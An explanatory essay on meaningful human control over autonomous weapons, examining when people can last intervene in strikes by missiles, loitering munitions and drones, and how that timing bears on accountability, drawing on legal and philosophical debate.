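# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and the timing of human intervention

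## What autonomous weapons are and when a person can act on them

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Newer ones include armed drones that search a battlefield for targets. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and much of the discussion has been about how much control people should keep. Timing is part of the problem, because minutes or hours can pass between the last human decision and the strike, and the scene may change in the meantime.

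Noah Tan describes a case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up and the tank crews have gone to look for cover. Suppose that the drones search the area, find a tank and destroy it along with the house beside it, killing the family inside. Engineers had designed the drones, officials had tested them, a commander had approved the target and an operator had launched the swarm. Someone at headquarters may have been watching a screen while it flew. Who should answer for the deaths depends in part on whether we consider the decision to launch, the last moment when somebody could have called the drones off, or the whole sequence from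 the design onwards.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The United States defined autonomous weapon systems in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and revised the wording in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the newer text, which counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped "human" from the older phrase "human operator", but the Pentagon also defined an operator as a person, so the change altered little. Another revision is due because a presidential memorandum ordered one in June 2026, which alarmed Senator Gallego (2026).

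The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gave a similar definition in 2021. Under this definition, a person activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

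Both definitions depend on what a weapon does after activation, and neither requires artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on the sophistication of the technology. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, therefore arguably qualifies as an autonomous weapon, while a much more advanced missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by a pilot does not. Under both definitions, a person still decides to use the weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US policy requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

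Weapons are also classified by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected; the Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts unless a person watching it intervenes, which is also called supervised operation. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without supervision. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can do this, and the drone can reportedly complete an attack without radio contact. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, because they can attack without further input even though an operator can override them.

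Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a force uses a machine as much as the machine itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack, which means the operator is in the loop.

The labels are also a poor guide to when a person can intervene. A fire-and-forget missile has a human in the loop because a person picks its target, yet usually nobody can recall it after launch. A ship's defensive gun that picks its own targets has a human only on the loop, but that human can switch it off between bursts. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, calls the loop "an unhelpful conceptual construct" in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. In her view, control in war consists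 of the processes and rules that people set up, and nobody has ever had full physical control of a weapon after releasing it.

### One attack from design to inquiry

The attack on the scattered tanks would run roughly as follows.

1. Design: engineers settle what the sensors can detect, which patterns count as a target, and whether the drones carry a data link for later orders.
2. Testing and legal review: officials find out how the drones perform and whether forces can use them lawfully.
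3. Planning and authorisation: staff choose the target, estimate the harm to civilians and set limits of area and time, and a commander approves the plan.
4. Activation: an operator launches the swarm.
5. Flight or search: the drones travel to the area and look for tanks.
6. Last point of human influence: this is the latest moment at which a person could still change who or what the drones hit.
7. Impact.
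8. Inquiry: investigators establish what happened and who must answer for it.

When in this order a person can last influence the drones depends on whether they have a working data link. If they have no link, the last chance is at activation, before the whole flight. A working link may allow a person to intervene until seconds before impact.

Several people share the work at most of these stages, even with ordinary weapons. The ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapons*, by Merel Ekelhof, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, the recommended bombs, the aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot then flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound,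 waits for a computer to suggest when to release them, and presses a switch. The bombs then steer by satellite signals. The pilot probably never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or make a legal assessment.

The F-16 example is useful because even in this crewed strike, with no autonomous weapon involved, the last person to act is among those who know least about the target. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the people who work on an attack, and that the first question should be how the military organisation secures it, before asking about the operator alone. However, she chose a strike planned well ahead, and says that the pilot's part in keeping an attack lawful may be very different when the target turns up during the mission.

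### Three meanings of "the last point"

People who disagree about the last point of human intervention can easily be talking about different things, because the phrase may refer to the last moment when a person did act, could have acted in principle, or could have acted in practice.

The last actual intervention is usually recorded. For the swarm, it is the launch, unless somebody sent a later order. In principle, a person could still intervene as long as the drones could receive an order to turn away and had time to carry it out, whether or not anyone had a reason to send one. In practice, somebody also had to be watching, notice that the tanks had scattered and that there was a house nearby, have the authority to call off the strike, and get the order through in time.

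All three moments occur at release for the F-16's bombs, but at different times in supervised missile defence systems. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that owned such systems, and explained that militaries automate them because an incoming missile may leave a person too little time to respond. The supervisor can in principle stop the system at any moment, but may be able to do little about a shot already under way, so in practice supervision means turning the system off when circumstances no longer suit it.

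The meaning an investigator adopts will affect who gets the blame. An investigator who looks for the last actual intervention will blame the operator who launched the swarm, while one who looks for the last chance in principle may blame an officer who had a working link but no idea that anything was wrong. The last chance in practice seems the fairest test of the three, but it is the hardest to establish afterwards. A force that did not bother to watch its weapons could also plead that nobody had a usable chance to stop them. To answer that plea, the investigator has to look further back, at whoever decided that nobody would watch the weapons.

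### Responsibility and accountability

Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal, and the three kinds need not fall on the same person. Causal responsibility means only that someone's conduct contributed to the result. The mechanic who fuelled the drones and the analyst who first spotted the tanks are both causally responsible. Moral responsibility means that someone deserves blame or credit, which normally depends on what they knew and what they could have done. Legal responsibility depends on the rules of a particular body of law. A commander may deserve blame for carelessness without having committed a crime, and a state may owe reparations for a strike even if no court could convict an individual for it.

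Accountability is the duty to answer for what happened and bear the consequences. Horowitz and Scharre treat it as a separate problem from moral responsibility. They worry that if a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, nobody will have to answer for it because no person chose that target. They see a problem of moral responsibility even when the weapon works, because someone has to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and a machine is not a moral agent.

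The fullest account of accountability in the early debate is in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes, the head of the British campaign group Article 36. In their view, accountability assigns responsibility to particular people after the event, and it also shapes conduct beforehand because people know that they will face consequences for "their actions or inactions". The word "inactions" matters for timing because, if people must answer for omissions, an officer who let the last chance to intervene pass can be held accountable, as well as those who set the attack in motion.

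Roff and Moyes also divide control into three layers over time. Before hostilities, people exercise it through design, purchasing and training; during hostilities, in each attack; and afterwards, through the procedures that hold people to account. They still consider control during attacks the most important. A general's strategic orders cannot replace the judgement of the commander who uses the weapon. That commander will find the results harder to predict the longer the weapon operates and the wider the area it covers.

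### The demand for "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. It was responding to an apparent contradiction in British policy, which it examined in *Killer Robots* (2013). A minister had just promised that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be "entirely legal". Article 36 replied that the minister's promise settled very little, since nobody imagines a weapon for which no person sets any limits. The group therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual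 attack.

It named three requirements but did not present them as a complete list. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects there, the reasons for proposing a given object as a target, and the mission's aims. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

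A commander could meet all of these requirements at the moment of launch. Others soon proposed requirements that apply after launch. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander must be able to react to any change since the attack was planned and have a means of aborting it quickly. Two years later, Roff and Moyes included "timely intervention" in their own list, but they allowed another system or process to intervene as well as a person, and they let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days.

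Horowitz and Scharre rejected the demand that a person be able to abort an attack after launch, because most weapons in history would fail it. They pointed out that nobody could call back a stone from a sling, and that only modern weapons have let commanders redirect a projectile in flight. Their argument shows that armies have long accepted weapons they could not recall. It is weaker when applied to a weapon that searches for targets, because such a weapon, unlike a stone, may select among several targets after launch.

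They also complained that the phrase is vague. Without a clear definition, they wrote, it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, found that people disagreed even about what humans should control: the weapon, its critical functions, or the individual attack. Some of this vagueness was deliberate. According to Roff's later account, Moyes privately described the phrase as a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table, and the 2016 paper presents the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the definition still needs work.

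For timing, "attack" is the more troublesome word. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, but Roff and Moyes concede that a single attack may include several strikes on several objects, and that nobody has fixed how far apart those objects may be or how long the attack may last. If a six-hour search over a district counts as one attack, the commander's decision at launch covers whatever the weapon hits in the sixth hour, but if every strike is a separate attack, a person must make a new judgement for each one. Roff and Moyes want to keep each attack small, and they would not let a weapon move from one attack to the next without a person's order.

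## How missiles, loitering munitions and drones differ in when they can be stopped

A weapon's ability to receive a new order in flight depends largely on whether it has a data link, which engineers and the officials who buy the weapon decide, often years before any attack. The order may still come too late to carry out, depending on the weapon's speed, who is watching, and whether the enemy is jamming the radio.

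### Missiles that nobody can call back

Fire-and-forget weapons steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. American forces have used such weapons since May 1943, when they first attacked German submarines with a torpedo that steered by sound, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the American think tank CNAS.

The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, is a less clear-cut example because it can receive information after launch. According to the magazine Providence, the pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. In a long-range attack, according to *AMRAAM* by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the missile first steers by inertial guidance, which calculates the missile's position from its movements, while the launching aircraft sends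 it updates on the target's position. Once the target is within range of the missile's own radar, the missile guides itself the rest of the way. At closer ranges it can rely on its own radar, and the pilot can turn to other targets. Air Combat Command's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022) calls this "launch and leave".

These updates carry the target's new position, and NAVAIR mentions no order to abandon the attack. A pilot who changed their mind could perhaps stop sending updates, but the missile might still find the target. The last point of human influence is therefore the launch or, on a generous reading, the moment when the missile's own radar takes over.

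A weapon that cannot be recalled after launch is riskier if it must also find its target. CNAS describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and has since retired. The crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the ship was not there, the missile used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch. A longer flight meant a larger search area, and presumably a greater chance that it contained somebody else's ship.

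The Pentagon considered the same problem on land with LOCAAS, a small weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly about 110 km and then search some 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought it too likely to hit the wrong target, especially if the search was long or the area large. A data link would have let an operator approve or stop the attack, but according to CNAS, the link would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

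### Cruise missiles that accept new orders

Early land-attack Tomahawks were also fire-and-forget weapons, each with one target that planners had chosen in advance. The Block IV version entered service in 2004. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), controllers can redirect it by satellite to any of 15 alternative targets stored on board, or to any other GPS coordinates. It can also circle over an area and send back camera images. The newer Block V can also receive new targets in flight.

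Several people take part in each of these strikes. Planners elsewhere usually prepare the mission and send it to the ship, whose crew loads it into the missile and fires, according to Task & Purpose. Lieutenant Byrnes, a strike officer on a destroyer, wrote in a note for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005) that a strike coordinator then names the controllers who will communicate with the missile. Byrnes added that a missile controller monitors the missile's status, and sends it new orders only when directed by the "tasking authority", the headquarters in charge of the strike. Another person, the channel controller, monitors the messages, according to NAVAIR's *Destroyer USS MILIUS Launches Tomahawk IV in West Coast Test*. The person who learns that something has changed may therefore have no authority to redirect the missile.

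Byrnes lists the orders that a controller can send. One switches the missile to a stored alternative, and another gives it a newly planned route and target. The most direct, the "aimpoint update", sends it straight to new coordinates without regard for high ground, air defences or the rules that keep aircraft apart. The list includes no simple order to abandon the attack, so a controller who wants to spare a target may have to redirect the missile to a known safe location, such as open sea or empty ground.

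The Navy has shown that the link works over great distances. Raytheon (2015), the manufacturer, described a test that year in which a Tomahawk fired from the destroyer Gridley took a photograph, sent it to fleet headquarters and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then directed it to a new aim point on an island off California, which it hit. *Tomahawk Asymmetric & Time Sensitive Strike* (Davison and Thumm, 2009) describes an earlier test in which special forces on the ground sent target coordinates to the Third Fleet's headquarters, which redirected a missile already in flight. Both tests were about hitting a new target and were not designed to find out how late a controller could steer the missile away from an old one.

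Accounts differ on how fast crews can redirect a missile in flight. RTX, Raytheon's parent company, advertises that the Tomahawk can change course "instantly on command", while Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, wrote that crews could redirect weapons of this kind "in a matter of minutes". Both could be right if the missile starts turning as soon as the order arrives but people need minutes to learn of a new target, agree on it and send the coordinates.

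Controllers often have many minutes in which to stop a cruise missile. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) gives the Tomahawk's range as 1,600 km, and GlobalSpec, an engineering website, gives its speed as about 880 km/h, so a flight at full range takes about 1 hour 49 minutes. In the test that Davison and Thumm described, the missile sent a scheduled status message every ten minutes, and controllers could request a message at other times. A Tomahawk covers nearly 150 km in ten minutes.

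### Loitering munitions with and without a wave-off

A loitering munition flies more slowly than a cruise missile and can wait near its target. The American Switchblade 600 is typical of those that an operator can call off. After launch, it circles while the operator studies its camera images and decides what to attack and when. The operator must arm it before it can attack. If civilians are too close, the operator can abort at any time, according to Seapower, using what the manufacturer calls a "wave-off". Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* puts the limit "within seconds of impact". After a wave-off, the operator can send the weapon to attack again.

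AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) lists the latest model's endurance as more than 50 minutes and its top speed as 185 km/h. At that speed it covers about 50 metres a second, compared with roughly 245 for a Tomahawk. An operator who sees a civilian when the weapon is a kilometre away therefore has about 20 seconds to stop it, rather than the four a Tomahawk would allow. The operator also loses less by cancelling, because the Switchblade can try again.

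The Israeli Harpy hunts radars. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's description, calls it "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget", and mentions no way to stop it after launch. The user launches it towards an area where enemy radars may be operating. It then circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal, which can take hours according to Deagel, an online arms catalogue, and dives on the source. On this description, the launch is the last point of human influence, however long the search lasts. Because the sensor detects radar signals and not people, the presence of civilians beside the antenna would not affect the attack.

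IAI sells a newer version, the Mini Harpy, with a camera as well as a radar seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists "Abort and re-attack capabilities", and the company told Janes, a defence publisher, that operators have control "up to the last moment". A force that hunts radars can therefore choose whether its operators will be able to intervene late. If it buys the older weapon and something goes wrong during the search, that choice partly explains what happened.

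Most loitering munitions now resemble the Switchblade in this respect, at least as advertised. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 of them and finds that manufacturers advertise most as having an operator who approves each strike, a two-way data link and a way to abort. The paper uses the word "advertised" because public sources reveal little about how forces use these weapons in battle. It is also unclear whether any force has used the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

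### Drones that finish the attack alone

An operator can wave off a drone only while the radio link to it works. In Ukraine, both sides use large numbers of FPV ("first-person view") drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming is most effective in the last stretch of the flight, and a drone that loses its link there usually crashes. Ukrainian companies have therefore added terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to the target without the pilot.

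DroneXL (2026) describes a drone that uses software from one such company, The Fourth Law. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it from up to 1,000 metres away, even if it is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. The drone then locks on and completes the attack alone, whether or not the link survives. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that an earlier module from the same company took over for the last 400 to 500 metres. At 100 km/h, a speed chosen for illustration, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 1,000 metres in 36. A longer lock-on range helps the pilot overcome jamming, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to intervene.

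The New York Times article *In Ukraine, a New Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born*, by C.J. Chivers (December 2025), describes a drone attack on a Russian team in the village of Borysivka. Another pilot had tried twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. For the third attempt, a pilot, Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa pointed the camera at one side of a building. His navigator, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed it was the right building. Lipa announced he had locked on, then flipped a switch that released the drone from human control. A Bumblebee can continue its attack even if it completely loses its link to the pilot, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026).

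Two people checked this target shortly before the attack, which the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example could not do. But they checked a building, so if the soldiers had left during the final approach and a civilian had walked in, the drone would presumably still have hit the same wall.

According to Trench Art, a military news site, Ukrainian forces began using the technique on a large scale in short-range FPV drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, reports that Russian jamming had failed to keep up by July 2026, since a drone that needs no link is immune to it. Drones can also fly unattended for much more than a few hundred metres. After Ukraine attacked Russian military aircraft in June 2025, its security service said in a statement quoted by Janes that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned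 route. It said their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached their designated targets.

A drone's pilot may still be able to intervene after terminal guidance takes over. The pilot of a Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor, a drone that attacks other drones, can lock on from up to 2 km away and press a button, after which the drone flies to the target by itself. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* reports that the pilot can still adjust the drone's thrust or blow it up by remote control. If the enemy jams the link, the pilot's last chance to intervene is at lock-on or whenever the signal failed.

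A pilot who locks on to a target near a jammer cannot know beforehand whether there will be a later chance to abort, so relying on one is risky. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that autonomy is most useful where the enemy cuts communications, which is also where people cannot recall the weapon. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal, but they do not seem to cover a drone that continues towards a target its pilot has chosen.

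### Uncrewed platforms that launch their own weapons

An uncrewed platform may wait or search for a target and then fire a separate weapon. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was an early example. After a crew laid it, the mine sat anchored to the sea floor and listened with sonar. If it detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on the submarine. No person had to act after activation, and the delay before the mine fired depended on when a submarine came by.

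CNAS nevertheless considers that the risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low. The mine did not target surface ships, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The people who laid the mine could not call back its torpedo, but they had limited what it could hit by choosing where to lay it. Choosing the location would not give the same assurance for a weapon searching for vehicles near a village.

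A platform of this kind can have two last points at which someone can intervene, one for the platform and one for whatever it releases. The CBU-105, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, is a bomb casing that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition selects an armoured vehicle for itself. Even if someone could have stopped the casing from opening, they could not have stopped the munitions after it opened. Similarly, a supervisor of an armed uncrewed boat might be able to forbid its next launch but not to influence the missile it had just fired.

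### The usable window

For a weapon with a working data link, this formula gives the time that people have to decide:

*Usable window = time from the new fact to impact − (time to notice it + time to send the order + time to divert the weapon)*

In a hypothetical strike, a commander authorises an attack on a rocket launcher parked beside a road, and an officer on a ship 1,600 km away launches a re-programmable missile. The missile will search a small area around the launcher's last known position and attack the first launcher its software recognises, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. An engineer wrote that software years earlier to find launchers, not civilians. At headquarters, a controller monitors the missile's data link and a reconnaissance drone's live video of the launcher. The missile flies for about 1 hour 49 minutes. Shortly before it arrives, a bus full of passengers stops next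 to the launcher.

Suppose that the controller needs 15 seconds to notice the bus, that an order takes 5 seconds to reach the missile, and that the missile needs 10 seconds to turn far enough away. These figures are invented too. The result depends on when the bus stops:

| | Early bus | Late bus |
|---|---|---|
| Bus stops | 60 seconds before impact | 25 seconds before impact |
| Controller notices it | 45 seconds before impact | 10 seconds before impact |
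| Latest time to send the order | 15 seconds before impact | 15 seconds before impact |
| Usable window | 30 seconds | None (5 seconds too late) |

With the early bus, the controller has 30 seconds to decide. With the late bus, the missile is still recallable for ten seconds after the bus stops. But the controller learns about the bus only after those ten seconds, when no order can divert the missile and save the passengers.

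The 30-second window also has to cover everything people do between noticing a problem and sending the missile a new command. If the controller must ask the commander for permission, as the Tomahawk procedure suggests, and the call takes 20 seconds, only 10 seconds remain for the decision. The controller also needs a safe place to send the missile, and finding one may use up the remaining time if nobody chose one before launch.

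The time it takes to notice a change is probably the least predictable of the three delays. The status messages that Byrnes describes cover the missile's distance and time to the target, its chance of destroying the target, and the results of its built-in tests, but they contain no information about a bus. Without the reconnaissance drone's video, the controller could watch the link closely for the whole flight and never learn that anything had changed.

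A long flight does not guarantee a long time to intervene. If the bus stops an hour after launch and stays there, the controller has more than 48 minutes to decide, but a bus that arrives in the last 25 seconds leaves no time to intervene, however long the flight. If the missile can circle, an unsure controller can postpone the impact and look again, as long as the order goes out in time. With a fire-and-forget missile, nobody could intervene after launch in either case, so the officer who launched it would be the last person able to change the outcome.

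In the case of the late bus, the commander approved a target that looked lawful, using information that was correct at the time, and the officer launched as ordered. The software found the launcher, as the engineer intended. The controller noticed the bus as fast as the arrangements allowed, but somebody had chosen those arrangements. With a second person watching the video, someone at headquarters might have noticed the bus in 8 seconds instead of 15, which would have left 2 seconds to decide.

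## The view that accountability belongs at the last chance to change the outcome

In the case of the early bus, the controller has 30 seconds in which to save the passengers, and everybody else involved in the attack has already done their part. If the controller lets those seconds pass, it seems natural to ask the controller for an explanation before asking the commander or the engineer. Several lawyers and philosophers have defended parts of a general view along these lines, which runs as follows:

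1. Killing cannot be undone, so nobody can correct a wrongful strike afterwards.
2. Knowledge of the target usually improves as impact nears, because people can see changes that the planners could not foresee.
3. Anyone who knows that a strike would wrongfully kill someone, and has the power to prevent it, must answer for the death if they let it happen.
4. Therefore a person should hold that power until the last feasible moment, and should be the first to answer for how they use it.

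The third premise matches how we judge people elsewhere. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has to explain why they didn't help, even if someone else pushed the swimmer in. Whoever pushed the swimmer has to answer too, so under this premise we first question the person who had the last chance to change the outcome, but we don't excuse anyone else.

The second premise, that the last person able to act has better information, is less secure. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example was the last person to act and knew less about the target than almost anyone else involved. Better information may exist shortly before impact but not reach the person who could use it, so the premise holds only if somebody has arranged for that person to see the target.

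### A decision close to the moment of death

In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), the American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell comes closest to making the whole argument. She holds that a human being must make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She begins from the premise that law and the just war tradition allow killing only as an exception, when circumstances make it necessary. Even a soldier with a legal right to kill must make a moral judgement about whether to do so. She doubts that anyone can program a conscience. Even if someone could, she would not give the decision to a machine that nobody can hold accountable.

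O'Connell was writing partly against Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military lawyers who had argued that people are never really absent from an attack because people build and program the weapon. She replied that they admitted this might happen long before the attack but had not addressed the implications. She thought most people would agree that a killing has no meaningful human involvement if the computer was programmed to kill months or years beforehand. On her view, the engineer who programmed the missile to recognise rocket launchers cannot substitute for the controller.

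The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh summarises O'Connell's argument in *Fire and Forget* (2021) as a claim about the "last reconsideration moment", which he compares to the final phone call to a governor before an execution. He rejects the argument because he thinks people sometimes judge better before launch. O'Connell's own demand is slightly different, since she wants a short interval between the decision and the death. A soldier who fires a rifle at close range meets that demand, although nobody can recall the bullet. The missile in the hypothetical strike would not meet it if nobody could act after launch, because the decision to launch would be almost two hours old at impact.

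A data link can shorten the interval. O'Connell gives the example of intercontinental ballistic missiles, which apparently cannot be stopped after launch. She suggests that a rule against autonomous killing might require states to refit them so that a person could abort a strike many minutes into the flight. She does not say how short the interval must be, but she thinks it might depend on the target, and that defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome could have more freedom to act alone.

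O'Connell's later essay, *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), is more specific. She adopts four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey: the person in control must understand the particular attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, keep the power to suspend or abort the attack, and have time to deliberate. She accepts that requiring all four amounts to banning autonomous weapons.

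### Time to think

The condition about deliberation owes much to Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, and that a person must make an informed and considered decision in every case. He reads the law of war as giving soldiers a duty to consider the lives an attack may take, rather than a calculation to perform, and he argues that a machine cannot take over that duty even if it makes fewer mistakes. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than a soldier, Asaro would have it advise the soldier.

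Asaro argues that placing a person in the loop is not enough. He imagines a poorly trained operator who sees a stream of designated targets on a screen and has to verify each one and press a button. Without time to deliberate, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* similarly call for "active cognitive participation in the attack", which would exclude someone who only watches a countdown.

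The demand for time is hard to reconcile with the demand for a late decision. The commander may have hours to think before launch, while the controller has 30 seconds at most. Asaro's 2012 article is mainly about the decision to start using force, which a commander could make well in advance. But when Asaro spoke for ICRAC at the UN talks in 2019, he repeated the group's demand that a person be able to react to changes since the attack was planned. If both demands are right, the last moment when somebody can still think about the strike is the one that matters, and it may come some time before the missile can no longer be diverted.

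### The freedom not to shoot

The case for late control has so far rested on preventing wrongful deaths, but the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks late control would matter even if every target were lawful. His article *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016) describes autonomous weapons as executing decisions that their programmers have already made. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he argues that this removes the chance to revise those decisions. Soldiers have often declined to fire at an enemy, even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon will carry out its programming.

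Enemy combatants have no right in war not to be killed. Leveringhaus still sees reason to keep a lawful decision to kill them revisable, because killing a person may be permissible but not desirable, and pity or mercy can be a good reason to hold back. Suppose no bus arrives in the hypothetical strike, but the controller sees the launcher's crew asleep on the ground beside it. The law of war may well allow the strike, but the controller might ask to let the missile circle until the crew have woken up and walked away.

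In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. They define meaningful human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target, so careful design and a careful launch do not count towards it. Their main point is that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never requires them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot an enemy soldier who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed the shot, and a machine that attacks every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that such machines would always use all the force the law permits against every legitimate target.

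Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger. Real soldiers fall far short of this, especially in combat, so a late human choice can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. The objection is weaker against Shany and Shereshevsky, who value the choice itself, even when a soldier spares someone on a whim, than against writers who rely on compassion. However, it is hard to say how many lives that choice is worth. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it, and that their argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that imitated human restraint. Leveringhaus makes a similar concession about casualties, although he puts the burden of proof on those who want to take people out of the decision. If a missile without a controller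 killed far fewer civilians, neither argument would clearly rule it out.

These arguments also make a stronger case that somebody should have a late choice than that any particular person should answer for a death. Shany and Shereshevsky deliberately leave individual responsibility aside. Leveringhaus holds that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the risk they impose on others, whatever happens later. A controller who lets the missile hit the sleeping crew may have missed a chance to be merciful, but has not caused a wrongful death. Holding the controller accountable for the bus still requires the premise about knowledge and power.

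### Who answers for the bus

With the early bus, the controller has enough time to intervene, so the controller is the first who must explain the outcome. This does not make the controller guilty, because there may be a good explanation. For example, every other place the missile could still reach may have been more crowded than the road.

If the controller needs permission to divert the missile and asks for it at once, the commander becomes the person with both the knowledge and the authority, and should answer for refusing. If the call takes 20 seconds, the controller has 10 left in which to obey or to divert the missile anyway. The freedom to disobey that Leveringhaus describes would matter a great deal in those seconds, but a force that punishes controllers for using it can hardly blame them for obeying.

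The inquiry should also use the time an attentive controller would have had. Suppose the controller was looking at a phone and noticed the early bus only 10 seconds before impact, when it was too late to send the order, as it was with the late bus. An attentive controller would have had 30 seconds. If the inquiry used the 10-second figure instead, inattention would become a defence.

### The moral crumple zone

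The person with the last chance to intervene may have had little say in how the system works. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

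One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover. But the stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the stall, and the two junior pilots had little practice flying by hand because they had spent years monitoring an autopilot. American news reports still focused on the crew. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over.

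That rule resembles a crude version of late accountability, in which anyone given a few seconds of control also gets the blame. Elish finds the same pattern in the response to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charging the safety driver, who had been looking down. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

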